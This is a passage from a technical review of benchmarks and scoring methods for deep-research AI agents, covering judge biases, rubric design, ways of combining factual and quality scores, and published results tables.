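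Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that model judges can favour their own outputs. When an output had failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50 per cent more likely to wrongly pass it if the output was their own than if it came from an unrelated model, even when a program could verify the criterion. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias in its own medical tests.

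Not every judge favours its own answers. On HealthBench, the two Llama judges were less lenient with theirs than with those of unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues did not test Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in DeepResearch Arena it gave o4-mini deep research higher checklist scores than it gave itself in both languages. Flash's second place in English is less secure. It led the next two systems by 0.84 on a 10-point scale, and a bias as large as the worst on HealthBench would erase that lead. A panel of judges from several developers would reduce the risk, although Pombal and colleagues found that panels do not remove the bias completely.

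### Results for eight systems from 2025

Wan and colleagues tested seven language models with web search and one purpose-built agent, OpenAI's o4-mini deep research. Developers have since released much stronger systems, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence about the scoring methods.

| System (English tasks) | Supported (%) | Contradicted (%) | Omitted (%) | Checklist (0–10) | Tokens (thousands) | References |
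|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o search preview | 50.0 | 8.9 | 41.1 | 2.41 | 1.21 | 4.24 |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 78.7 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 2.23 | 1.07 | 3.83 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.5 | 10.9 | 26.6 | 2.21 | 1.10 | 4.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8 | 2.8 | 19.4 | 2.43 | 1.20 | 3.51 |
| o4-mini deep research | 77.2 | 4.3 | 18.5 | 4.03 | 5.59 | 29.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 14.3 | 20.6 | 2.97 | 4.29 | 23.86 |
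| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7 | 3.4 | 18.0 | 3.81 | 64.09 | 29.54 |
| Grok 4 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 2.97 | 3.16 | 20.59 |

On the Chinese tasks the same systems scored as follows.

| System (Chinese tasks) | Supported (%) | Contradicted (%) | Omitted (%) | Checklist (0–10) | Tokens (thousands) | References |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o search preview | 85.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 2.00 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
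| GPT-4o mini search preview | 55.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 2.05 | 2.23 | 2.07 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.5 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| o4-mini deep research | 75.8 | 18.2 | 6.1 | 3.88 | 12.5 | 37.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 4.03 | 9.14 | 21.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 3.58 | 19.78 | 28.07 |
| Grok 4 | 50.0 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 2.97 | 6.60 | 19.95 |

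The best checklist score was 4.03, which o4-mini deep research reached in English and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Chinese. Grok 4 had the highest supported rate in English and the lowest in Chinese, and the reverse was true of GPT-4o search preview.

Supported rates are hard to compare between systems because each system has its own set of key points. In English, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini deep research have almost the same rate, 77.8 and 77.2 per cent. But GPT-4.1 cited an average of 3.5 pages per report, while o4-mini deep research cited nearly 30. Covering most of the important material on 30 pages is harder than covering it on three or four, and the supported rate doesn't account for this.

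In every row the three rates add up to 100, apart from rounding, because the judge puts each key point in exactly one category. This makes the "efficiency score" redundant. Wan and colleagues define it as the supported rate divided by the sum of the other two. If the supported rate is s per cent, the other two must sum to 100 − s, so

efficiency = s / (100 − s).

A supported rate of 50 per cent always gives an efficiency of 1, and 80 per cent always gives 4. The score stretches the gaps between systems but can never change their order. (In the heat-pump example, deleting study B would make it infinite.)

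Efficiency also doesn't distinguish between contradicting a source and leaving something out. In English, GPT-4o mini search preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash both have a supported rate of 78.7 per cent and therefore an efficiency of about 3.7. But GPT-4o mini contradicted 8.5 per cent of its key points and Flash 3.4 per cent. For most readers, a report that misstates its sources is worse than one that leaves out some details, so the contradicted rate is worth reporting separately.

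Wan and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini deep research had the highest efficiency, which is right if one averages the supported rates for English and Chinese. In English alone, Grok 4 comes first with 83.3/16.7, or about 5.0, and in Chinese alone, GPT-4o search preview comes first with 85/15, or about 5.7.

### Different abilities, or length and noise?

If the factual and quality scores measure different abilities, they should sometimes rank systems differently. We calculated the Spearman correlations below from the eight published rows; Wan and colleagues do not report them.

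| Scores compared | English | Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supported rate and checklist score | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| Checklist score and tokens | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Supported rate and tokens | 0.14 | 0.19 |

For the first English figure, the squared rank differences sum to 55 when tied systems share the average of their ranks, so the coefficient is 1 − 6 × 55/(8 × 63) = 0.35. For Chinese, they sum to 98, which gives −0.17. With only eight systems, a coefficient must be above about 0.74 or below about −0.74 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the supported rate and the checklist score show no clear relationship in either language.

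This is roughly what Wan and colleagues would predict. An agent may repeat its sources accurately without comparing them or designing a sensible study, and another may do both of those well but misreport its sources. If so, dropping either score would lose information, and a developer can use GPT-4.1's combination of few contradictions and a low checklist score to see what to improve.

Noise could produce the same weak correlation. The correlation between two imperfect scores is roughly the correlation between the underlying abilities multiplied by the square root of the product of the scores' reliabilities. If the checklist had a reliability of 0.87 and the supported rate had a reliability of 0.2, their expected correlation would be √(0.87 × 0.2), or about 0.42, even if both measured the same ability.

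The English and Chinese results suggest that noise is a serious problem for the supported rate. Checklist rankings in the two languages have a correlation of about 0.87, so systems that did well in one language usually did well in the other. For supported rates the correlation is about −0.70. Wan and colleagues attribute Grok 4's fall from 83.3 to 50 per cent to poor generalisation across languages. That is plausible for one system, but it would not explain why GPT-4o search preview rose from 50 to 85 per cent.

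The supported rates may also rest on very few key points. Wan and colleagues do not give the totals, but the published percentages match fractions with small denominators. GPT-4.1 mini's Chinese rates of 76.5, 5.9 and 17.6 per cent, for example, match 13, 1 and 3 key points out of 17. Totals of 33 or fewer reproduce seven of the eight Chinese rows, and totals of up to 120 reproduce all the English ones. Rates based on thousands of key points would be unlikely to match so many of these fractions by chance. If GPT-4.1 mini's total was 17, its supported rate has a margin of error of about ±20 points (1.96 × √(0.765 × 0.235/17) = 0.20), enough to move it past most of its competitors. However, both KAE and ACE agreed well with human ratings in a separate test by Wan and colleagues, which counts against the noise explanation.

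Checklist scores look more stable, but they rise with length, as the report scores in *RubricAtlas* do. The correlation between checklist score and token count is 0.92 in English and 0.83 in Chinese. The token column is labelled only "Avg. Token", so the counts may include text other than the finished report. One explanation for the correlation is that the judge favors longer reports. The criteria include "comprehensive" performance measures in the hypergraph checklist and coverage of every essential element in the grading instructions, and both are easier to satisfy in a long report.

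Longer reports may also score higher because they are better. In English, four of the eight systems averaged about 1,100 to 1,200 tokens and scored between 2.21 and 2.43, while the other four averaged at least 3,160 tokens and scored 2.97 or more. The longer reports cited 20 to 30 pages each and the shorter ones three to five. A detailed experimental protocol is hard to fit into 1,200 tokens, and a human expert would probably prefer the longer reports too. Longer reports also did not always score higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash used more than 11 times as many tokens as o4-mini deep research in English and scored slightly lower.

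Other studies suggest that model judges respond to both length and content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave judges pairs of answers in which the longer one was either padded or more complete. One judge, labelled Flash, had a bias of +0.24 towards padded answers (zero means no preference), but it also picked the complete answer over a truncated one every time.

A well-designed rubric can avoid most of this length bias. *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for deep-research agents, found a Spearman correlation of only 0.10 between length and quality score across 800 reports. Its judge gets expert guidance for each task and is told not to give a high score to a report that fails the experts' requirements, whatever the report's other strengths. DeepResearch Arena's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had only the checklist it had written itself.

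*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) examined the mistakes model judges make when they rank research reports. It attributed 7.7 per cent of them to length or structure and 63.5 per cent to judging on features outside the rubric. It also found that scoring reports one at a time, as ACE does, often tied reports that clearly differed in quality or ranked them in the wrong order. These results suggest that length may be a smaller problem than the 0.92 correlation implies, but they do not make the checklist score more trustworthy overall.

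*DeepResearchGym*, by comparison, bases its factual score on the same key points for every system. When its seven systems used their own search tools, the share of key points they covered and their grades for insight ranked them in the same order. Two of the seven were designed for short answers and came last on both measures, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is, but the other five also kept the same order. So factual coverage and graded quality can agree when every agent is checked against the same key points. Some of the disagreement in DeepResearch Arena may come from letting each agent supply its own key points.

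There is still reason to keep the scores separate, because even if facts and quality usually go together, a reader might wrongly trust a well-argued report that contradicts its sources. But results from eight systems cannot show that KAE and ACE measure two distinct abilities. Evaluators could test the effect of length by padding the same reports or cutting repetition, then grading them again. They could test the factual score by using many more key points from a common set of sources and checking whether the rankings still reverse between languages.

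## Other ways to combine factual checks with graded quality

DeepResearch Arena checks a report against facts from the pages the agent cites, has a model write the quality criteria, and reports the factual and quality scores separately. Evaluators can change each of these choices independently. They could take the facts from another agent's report or fix them in advance, have people write or review the criteria, or use a formula to combine the two scores into one.

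### Grading a report against another report

To build *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) filtered 96,147 user queries to a chatbot with web search down to 44,019 that called for deep research, and sorted these into 22 fields. Experts with PhDs or long practical experience then wrote 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with roughly the same mix of fields as the queries.

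A method called RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation) grades quality. For each task, a judge model divides the weight among four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times and averages the results. It also writes detailed criteria within each dimension and assigns each a weight.

The judge then reads the agent's report alongside a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges tended to give uniformly high scores to reports they read alone. If S_agent and S_ref are the weighted totals for the two reports,

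RACE score = 100 × S_agent / (S_agent + S_ref).

A report as good as the reference scores 50. An agent can take a completely different approach from the reference and still score well.

Suppose the heat-pump task has two criteria for depth: explaining why the field studies conflict (weight 0.6) and naming what they left unmeasured (weight 0.4). The agent's report gets 8 and 7 out of 10, so its depth score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6. The reference report gets 6 and 7, so its depth score is 6.4. The other dimensions are scored the same way.

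| Dimension | Weight | Agent's report | Reference report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Depth | 0.40 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Readability | 0.10 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 7.64 | 7.36 |

The RACE score is 100 × 7.64/15.00, or 50.9.

This formula narrows the gaps between scores. A report whose total is 10 per cent higher than the reference's gets only 52.4, and a score of 45 means the total was about 18 per cent lower (45/55 = 0.82). The highest possible score also depends on how the judge rates the reference. If the judge gives the reference 7.5 out of 10, a perfect report scores 10/17.5, or 57.1.

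Du and colleagues tested which parts of RACE matter by removing them one at a time and comparing the results with experts' preferences between pairs of reports. Agreement was 71.3 per cent for the full method. It fell to 68.3 per cent when every task used the same criteria and to 66.6 per cent without the reference report, so tailored criteria and the reference both seem to help. Removing all the weights made almost no difference, with agreement at 71.1 per cent.

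The choice of reference is a weakness, though. Du and colleagues used Gemini Deep Research's reports as the references and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and Gemini Deep Research came first with 48.88. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference in other judges. If Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same bias, it would raise the reference's total as well as Gemini's own, so it might hurt rival agents more than it helped Gemini.

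### Counting supported citations

RACE does not check facts, which is the job of a separate method, FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness). None of RACE's four dimensions is defined in terms of accuracy, and its judge doesn't get the text of the sources.

A model extracts each statement that has a citation, pairs it with the cited URL, and merges pairs that state the same fact. A program fetches the page, and the model decides whether the text supports the statement. FACT then produces two figures. Citation accuracy is the share of statements that their cited pages support, calculated for each task and then averaged. Effective citations is the average number of supported statements per task. If the cited pages support 18 of an agent's 20 statements on one task and 30 of 60 on another, its citation accuracy is (90 + 50)/2 = 70 per cent and it has (18 + 30)/2 = 24 effective citations.

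FACT starts from the report's statements, whereas DeepResearch Arena starts from the cited pages. FACT can therefore penalise an invented statistic if the agent attached a citation to it. But FACT ignores statements without citations, so an agent could raise its citation accuracy by removing its weakest citations and keeping the claims.

A report can score higher on effective citations by citing more, even if its citations are less accurate. Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 effective citations per report with an accuracy of 81.4 per cent, while Perplexity Deep Research averaged 31 with 90.2 per cent. These figures imply roughly 25 unsupported statements in a typical Gemini report and three or four in a Perplexity one. Gemini's report might therefore suit a reader who plans to check every claim better than one who plans to rely on it without checking.

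The benchmark's leaderboard ranks agents by an overall score based on RACE alone. Across the 16 systems in Du and colleagues' results, the Spearman correlation between RACE scores and citation accuracy is −0.29, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few systems. A high rank is therefore little evidence that an agent's citations are accurate.

In April 2026, the DeepResearch Bench project page listed Xiaoyi DeepResearch first with 57.00, ahead of Cellcog Max with 56.67. In May, the team replaced the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.5 because Google was about to retire the older model, and put the new scores on a separate leaderboard. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) reproduces official entries from 14 September, including SPIA DeepResearch at 55.12 and an Infosys agent at 51.12. Scores from the two judges aren't comparable, so the drop from 57 to 55 is not evidence that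 agents got worse.

### Checklists for questions whose answers change

The tasks in *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) often require current information, so a reference report from April 2025 is less useful for a question about this year's market. Some of the 100 tasks include a placeholder that the evaluator replaces with the test date. The tasks also specify details such as the intended reader and format, because an agent that guesses these wrongly may lose marks for reasons unrelated to research.

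GPT-5 drafts a checklist for each task, and experts review every item, marking it as appropriate, inappropriate, unnecessary or in need of changes. Other experts check these decisions and settle disagreements. Building the benchmark took more than 1,500 hours of human work.

For a task on the American market for AI services, one item requires the report to give the market size for 2024 and 2025. Because the item doesn't specify the figures, it stays valid when they change, but a report with the wrong figures can also pass.

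The evaluators therefore use six measures:

- Coverage is the share of the task's checklist that the report satisfies.
- Presentation is the share of ten fixed items that it satisfies, such as correct grammar and no skipped citation numbers.
- Consistency starts at 100 and falls with each contradiction the judge finds within the report.
- Citation association starts at 100 and falls with each factual claim that lacks a proper citation.
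- Depth is how often the report beats one by Open Deep Research, an open-source agent, in a direct comparison.
- Citation accuracy is a count of dead links, irrelevant pages and claims that the cited page doesn't support.

Most of these measures average the scores of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Wang, Ming and colleagues also tried asking judges for a single rating on a scale such as 0 to 10, as DeepResearch Arena does for each criterion. These ratings agreed with people's less than 60 per cent of the time, because judges that rated a report well overall rarely checked it for errors.

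The published average includes only coverage, presentation, consistency and citation association. These count equally, so a point for tidy formatting raises the average as much as a point for answering the question. GPT-4.1 and Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro have almost the same average, 65.6 and 65.8, although GPT-4.1 satisfied 63.6 per cent of the coverage items and Sonar only 46.7 per cent. Sonar made up the difference mainly on presentation, where it scored 79.6 and GPT-4.1 scored 66.0.

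Leaving citation accuracy out of the average also matters, because a system can score well and still make many citation errors. Open Deep Research had the highest average, 73.7, followed by GPT-5 with 73.1. But Wang, Ming and colleagues found an average of 91.9 citation errors per market-analysis report for Open Deep Research and 65.0 for GPT-5. These are counts, not rates, so a report with more citations has more chances for error, though readers still encounter every error.

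### Multiplying quality, focus and trustworthiness

*DR. BENCH* (2025) criticises DeepResearch Bench for relying on static reference reports and for ignoring whether cited sources are credible. It has 214 tasks in ten domains, and experts prepare a bundle of reference material for each one. A formula then multiplies three quantities:

score = 100 × quality × (1 − drift) × trust boost.

Quality is the average of two rubric scores. One rubric is specific to the task, has at least eight items, and is worth 30 points. The other is the same for every report and has 48 items worth 73 points. A report that earns 21 of the 30 points and 44 of the 73 has a quality of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.65.

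Drift measures whether the report stays on topic, using five keywords that it should contain and five that suggest digression. For each keyword, the evaluator calculates

usage = min(frequency / expected frequency, 1) × relevance / 5,

where a model grades relevance from 1 to 5. If the average usage is U₊ for the expected keywords and U₋ for the unwanted ones, then

drift = 0.7 × (1 − U₊) + 0.3 × U₋.

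With U₊ = 0.5 and U₋ = 0.2, drift is 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41, so the report keeps 59 per cent of its quality score.

The trust boost rewards a report for citing web pages that the experts selected, or other pages on the same websites:

trust boost = 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × share of expert pages cited + 0.3 × share of citations from the same sites).

The formula adds 1 to the number of citations when it calculates the second share. If the report has 19 citations, including one of the four expert pages and five others from the same sites, the boost is 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 5/20) = 1.05. The final score is 100 × 0.65 × 0.59 × 1.05, or about 40.3.

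In the published results, the trust boost ranged from 1.003 to 1.038 across 13 systems, so citing the experts' preferred sources added less than 4 per cent to a score. Drift cut every system's score roughly in half. Kimi-K2 had the highest quality, 0.671, but came fourth overall, largely because it used the keywords less well than the three systems above it.

This gives a crude measure a lot of influence. For a task on electric vehicles, *DR. BENCH* treats "fuel cars" as a sign of digression, although a good report might compare the two. The trust boost also depends only on which pages an agent cites, so an agent can earn it while misreporting them. The task-specific rubric covers factual accuracy, but those points go into the quality average, so points for structure or insight can make up for points lost to factual errors.

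### A reference built from Wikipedia

In DeepResearch Arena, an agent can improve its factual score by removing a citation. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building the reference before any agent sees the question. It starts from 48 Wikipedia articles, two in each of 24 domains, on subjects such as the physician John Snow and the Cunard shipping line. A program follows links up to three steps out from each article, and Claude Opus 4.8 selects which links to keep. This produces a tree in which every link represents a relation between two subjects.

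The model then picks groups of ten main branches. For each group, it writes a research question that doesn't list the relations. It also writes one criterion per relation. This yields 144 cases and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per case. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether a report covers each relation, and partial coverage counts as zero.

Huang and colleagues measure breadth and depth separately. For breadth, a relation with further links below it gets

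B = 0.6x + 0.4 × (average B of the relations below it),

where x is 1 if the report covers the relation and 0 if not. A relation at the end of a chain simply gets x. The breadth score for the case is the average over the ten main branches.

Depth gives more credit for following one line of connected facts a long way. The formula is

D = 0.25x + 0.75d × (0.75 + 0.25x),

where d is a weighted average of the depth scores below the relation. The highest score gets a weight of 1, the next 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. Suppose a relation has two others below it, and a report covers the relation and one of the two. Then B is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Since d is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, D is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.75. If the report covers the lower relation but misses the connecting one, B falls to 0.2 and D to 0.375.

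Most of the criteria carry little weight in breadth. About 80 per cent of them concern relations three links from the starting article, and together these account for only 16 per cent of breadth when the branches are complete (0.4 × 0.4). The ten relations closest to the starting article account for 60 per cent.

The overall score for a case is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, √(breadth × depth), which penalises imbalance. Scores of 50 and 50 give 50, while 90 and 10 give 30. Claude Opus 5 scored highest overall, at 57.04 per cent, followed by Grok 4.5 at 50.98 per cent.

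A Claude model selected the relations and wrote the criteria, which may have helped Claude Opus 5. Huang and colleagues tested this by having Kimi K2.6 rebuild the benchmark for ten cases. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to tell how much of the original lead came from using a Claude model to build the benchmark.

Drawing the criteria from Wikipedia also affects the scores. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53 with its own web search and 47.94 when it could search only a copy of Wikipedia. The two set-ups used different workflows, which may explain part of the gap. As in *DeepResearchGym*, reports get no credit for better research that the fixed reference doesn't include. The criteria also can't penalise false statements about anything they don't cover, so *DRBench Pro* measures coverage and needs a separate factual check.

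### Three choices, five designs

| Benchmark | Reference | Who sets the quality or coverage criteria | How the scores are joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Arena | Pages the agent cites | A model | Facts and quality reported separately |
| DeepResearch Bench | Another agent's report for quality; cited pages for facts | A model, within four fixed dimensions | Reported separately, but quality alone decides the overall score |
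| LiveResearchBench | Cited pages for citation accuracy; a baseline report for depth | A model drafts the coverage checklists and experts review them | Four measures averaged, two reported separately |
| *DR. BENCH* | Pages and keywords chosen by experts | Experts | Quality, focus and trustworthiness multiplied |
| DRBench Pro | Relations taken from Wikipedia | A model, using Wikipedia's text | Geometric mean of breadth and depth |

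### How the joining rule can change the winner

Two hypothetical reports cover heat-pump savings. Report A describes the field studies correctly but never explains why they disagree, so it scores 95 for accuracy and 30 for insight. Report B offers a persuasive explanation for the disagreement and a way to test it, but half of its factual claims are wrong, so it scores 50 for accuracy and 70 for insight.

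| Rule | Report A | Report B | Higher score |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Separate scores (accuracy, insight) | 95, 30 | 50, 70 | A for accuracy, B for insight |
| Average | 62.5 | 60.0 | A |
| Product, out of 100 | 28.5 | 35.0 | B |
| Geometric mean | 53.4 | 59.2 | B |
| Insight with an accuracy bonus of up to 20 per cent | 35.7 | 77.0 | B |

Reporting accuracy and quality as separate scores avoids assuming how much accuracy a reader would give up for insight. But it ranks one report above another only when that report is at least as good on both scores. A leaderboard has to order every entry, and ordering them by the quality score alone, as DeepResearch Bench does, in effect gives accuracy a weight of zero.

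Averaging two scores lets a gain in one make up for a loss in the other at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a point of insight always makes up for a lost point of accuracy, so a report with no correct claims and perfect insight would score 50. A small change in the weights can also change which report wins. Report A wins here when accuracy counts for half the score, but report B wins by 61.0 to 59.25 when accuracy counts for 45 per cent. ScholarQA-CS2, another benchmark for research reports, averages four metrics, so it also allows trade-offs at fixed rates.

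Multiplying the two scores makes sense only if accuracy and insight are each worth little without the other. A low score on either one lowers the product, not just low accuracy. For report A, one more point of insight adds 0.95 to the product, while one more point of accuracy adds only 0.30, so report B scores higher even though half its facts are wrong. Multiplying reliably gives an inaccurate report a low score only when its accuracy is close to zero.

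The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it always ranks two reports in the same order as the product does. It can still change the ranking of agents when evaluators average over several tasks. Suppose one agent scores 90 on both measures for one task and 10 on both for another, while a second agent scores 60 on both measures for both tasks. The first agent ranks higher by average product (41 to 36), but the second ranks higher by average geometric mean (60 to 50).

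The last row of the table applies the form of the trust boost in *DR. BENCH* to accuracy. Perfect accuracy then raises a report's score by at most a fifth compared with no accuracy, which is hard to defend for research. A minimum standard would make more sense when readers intend to rely on the facts. For example, evaluators could require 90 per cent accuracy and rank the reports that pass by insight. Report B would then fail. The judge in *DEER* follows a similar rule. However, a strict cut-off fails a report with 89 per cent accuracy and passes one with 90, even though the difference may be measurement error.

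All of these rules also let a judge grade insight before anyone checks the facts. If report B misstates the survey result it uses to explain the missing savings, its insight score of 70 is too high, and a formula applied afterwards can't distinguish a central error from a trivial one. Evaluators could check the claims first, show the judge which ones failed, and ask it to grade only the reasoning that holds without them.

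## The case for criteria written by experts

A good formula for combining scores doesn't help if the rubric has the wrong criteria. Suppose a model writes a rubric for the heat-pump report that requires several field studies, a comparison of their results and a clear conclusion, but not a check on whether the studies corrected for the weather. Agents that overlook the weather would then get full marks. A heating engineer might check for that correction first, because a mild winter lowers heating bills whatever the heating system.

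The argument for having experts write the criteria is that a model that can't do a piece of research may not know what good research on it requires. In *ResearcherBench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this argument about frontier AI research, where they think recognising a valuable insight takes deep knowledge of the field. Sharma and colleagues object to LiveResearchBench's expert-reviewed checklists, arguing that having experts correct a model's draft may not be enough because the draft can anchor them. An expert who reads twenty sensible criteria may approve them all without noticing that the most important one is missing.

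However, writing criteria for a report can be easier than producing the report. A model doesn't have to run a field study to know that a report on one should give the sample size. Several researchers have tested whether models leave out important criteria.

### Writing every criterion by hand

ResearchRubrics, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria. One person drafts a task and its rubric, a second reviews them and revises them with the first, and a third makes a final independent check. No model suggests criteria at any stage. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per task.

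Some criteria cover what the task explicitly requires. Others cover what a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as side effects in a report on a medical treatment. The rest cover synthesis, references, communication and following instructions.

A model judge gives each criterion a verdict of 1, 0.5 (for partial satisfaction) or 0, and a report loses points when it satisfies a criterion with a negative weight. The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights. A rubric for the heat-pump report might work like this:

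| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explains how the field studies measured savings | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Reconciles their conflicting results | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Checks whether they corrected for the weather | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions installation costs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Presents a manufacturer's laboratory figure as a field result | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| Total | 14 (positive weights) | | 5 |

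The report scores 5/14, or 0.36. Without the laboratory figure, it would have scored 9/14, or 0.64. Sharma and colleagues also tried strict grading, which counts partial satisfaction as zero and would give the same report 3/14, or 0.21.

Negative weights let a rubric penalise an error directly, which most of the schemes in the previous section can't do. But they work only for errors that somebody foresaw. If the report also described an invented field study, none of these five criteria would penalise it for that.

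In the first tests, in 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7 per cent, OpenAI's agent 66.4 and Perplexity's 56.6. About half of the failures involved unstated requirements or synthesis. This somewhat supports having people write the rubrics, since a model writing them would also have to identify requirements that the task doesn't mention.

Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing and evaluating tasks, rather than a specialist in the subject. Participants worked only on subjects they knew, but historical analysis is one of the two largest categories, and an engineer who reads a lot of history may not know what a historian would check. ResearchRubrics is therefore a better example of careful human writing than of specialist knowledge.

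### Specialists in their own fields

ResearcherBench is much narrower. Its 65 questions are about AI research and come from laboratory discussions, interviews and scientific forums. One is whether the transformer, the design behind most language models, could be reworked to process video, audio and text with equal efficiency. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a software tool whose developers later regraded the benchmark. It reports 931 criteria, about 14 per question, with weights from 1 to 3.

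People with training or professional experience in AI wrote these criteria, starting from key insights that Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted from discussion records, papers and other background material. Experts checked the list of insights and added what was missing, and annotators then turned it into criteria. This process carries the same risk of anchoring as LiveResearchBench's. It is also in tension with Xu and colleagues' view that models can't reliably write such criteria, although finding insights in experts' own discussions is easier than coming up with them.

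In spring 2025, OpenAI's agent satisfied 70.3 per cent of the weighted criteria and Google's 69.3 per cent, while the other five systems scored below 50. All the systems did best on "open consulting" questions, which ask for opinions about trends and strategy. Xu and colleagues conclude that such agents are especially promising as partners for developing new ideas. A simpler explanation for the result is that criteria for open questions are broader and easier to satisfy. The rubrics also list only insights that the experts already had or had found in the literature, so an agent gets no credit for an idea that is new to the experts.

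For *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had specialists write both the questions and the rubrics. For the Research set, 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote problems that would take a researcher at least three to five hours. At least two other experts reviewed each problem. The team collected more than 200 problems and published 60, divided equally among physics, chemistry and biology.

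Each question has a ten-point rubric that covers intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. One chemistry question is about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules whose parts are joined by nitrogen atoms. An answer gets a point for explaining that the traditional synthesis forms all the nitrogen bridges at once and so gives chemists little control over them. It gets half a point for mentioning that the traditional synthesis has limits without explaining this one.

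An answer needs seven points to pass, and the benchmark reports the share of questions passed. A model that earned six points on every question would therefore score zero. One that earned seven on half the questions and nothing on the rest would score 50 per cent, despite its lower average.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 both passed 25 per cent of the Research questions. GPT-5.2 got 77 per cent on a companion set of olympiad-style problems with short answers, which is more evidence that success on short answers doesn't carry over to open-ended work. The 25 per cent itself is less informative, because on 60 questions it has a margin of error of about ±11 points (1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60) = 0.11), and the team dropped or rewrote questions on which OpenAI's internal models did well. Developers have also released far stronger models since. Because the problems are self-contained, they test scientific reasoning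 more than the ability to find and compare sources.

### Criteria from articles that experts have already written

DeepResearch Bench II draws its criteria from investigative articles by experts instead of asking experts to write rubrics from scratch. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the benchmark has 132 tasks and 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task. The developers extracted the criteria automatically, revised them by hand and had experts review them for more than 400 hours, or about two and a half minutes per criterion. ResearchRubrics took more than an hour per criterion, although that figure includes writing the tasks.

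Agents are not supposed to use the original article. If the sentence that would satisfy a criterion cites that article, the agent gets −1 for the criterion instead of 1. This discourages copying, but an agent could still read the article and cite something else.

Meituan, the Chinese company that developed LongCat, tested its own agent and three commercial ones on both benchmarks in 2026. The last three columns break down the DeepResearch Bench II score by type of criterion.

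| Agent (underlying model) | ResearchRubrics (%) | DeepResearch Bench II (%) | Information recall | Analysis | Presentation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LongCat | 79.8 | 51.4 | 46.4 | 60.7 | 83.1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 74.2 | 47.2 | 42.0 | 52.3 | 87.0 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 72.9 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 51.2 | 81.0 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 64.9 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 51.3 | 84.8 |

The highest score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard is 56.1 per cent, on 130 public tasks. All four agents in the table write presentable reports but omit more than half of the information the criteria require. A judge giving one overall grade could easily miss these omissions.

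LongCat may lead partly because Meituan's team used subsets of both benchmarks while developing the agent. The Gemini score on ResearchRubrics is lower than the 2025 score, possibly because the team ran the agent with one of Google's lighter models.

### What models leave out

Unlike these benchmarks, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares expert criteria with model-written ones for the same tasks. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already judged one answer to be better. The pairs are deliberately difficult. In many, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.

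For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote lists of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. Model judges then picked the better answer under three conditions: no rubric, a rubric the judge wrote, and the human rubric. Everything else stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human choice.

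| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | Human minus own | No rubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
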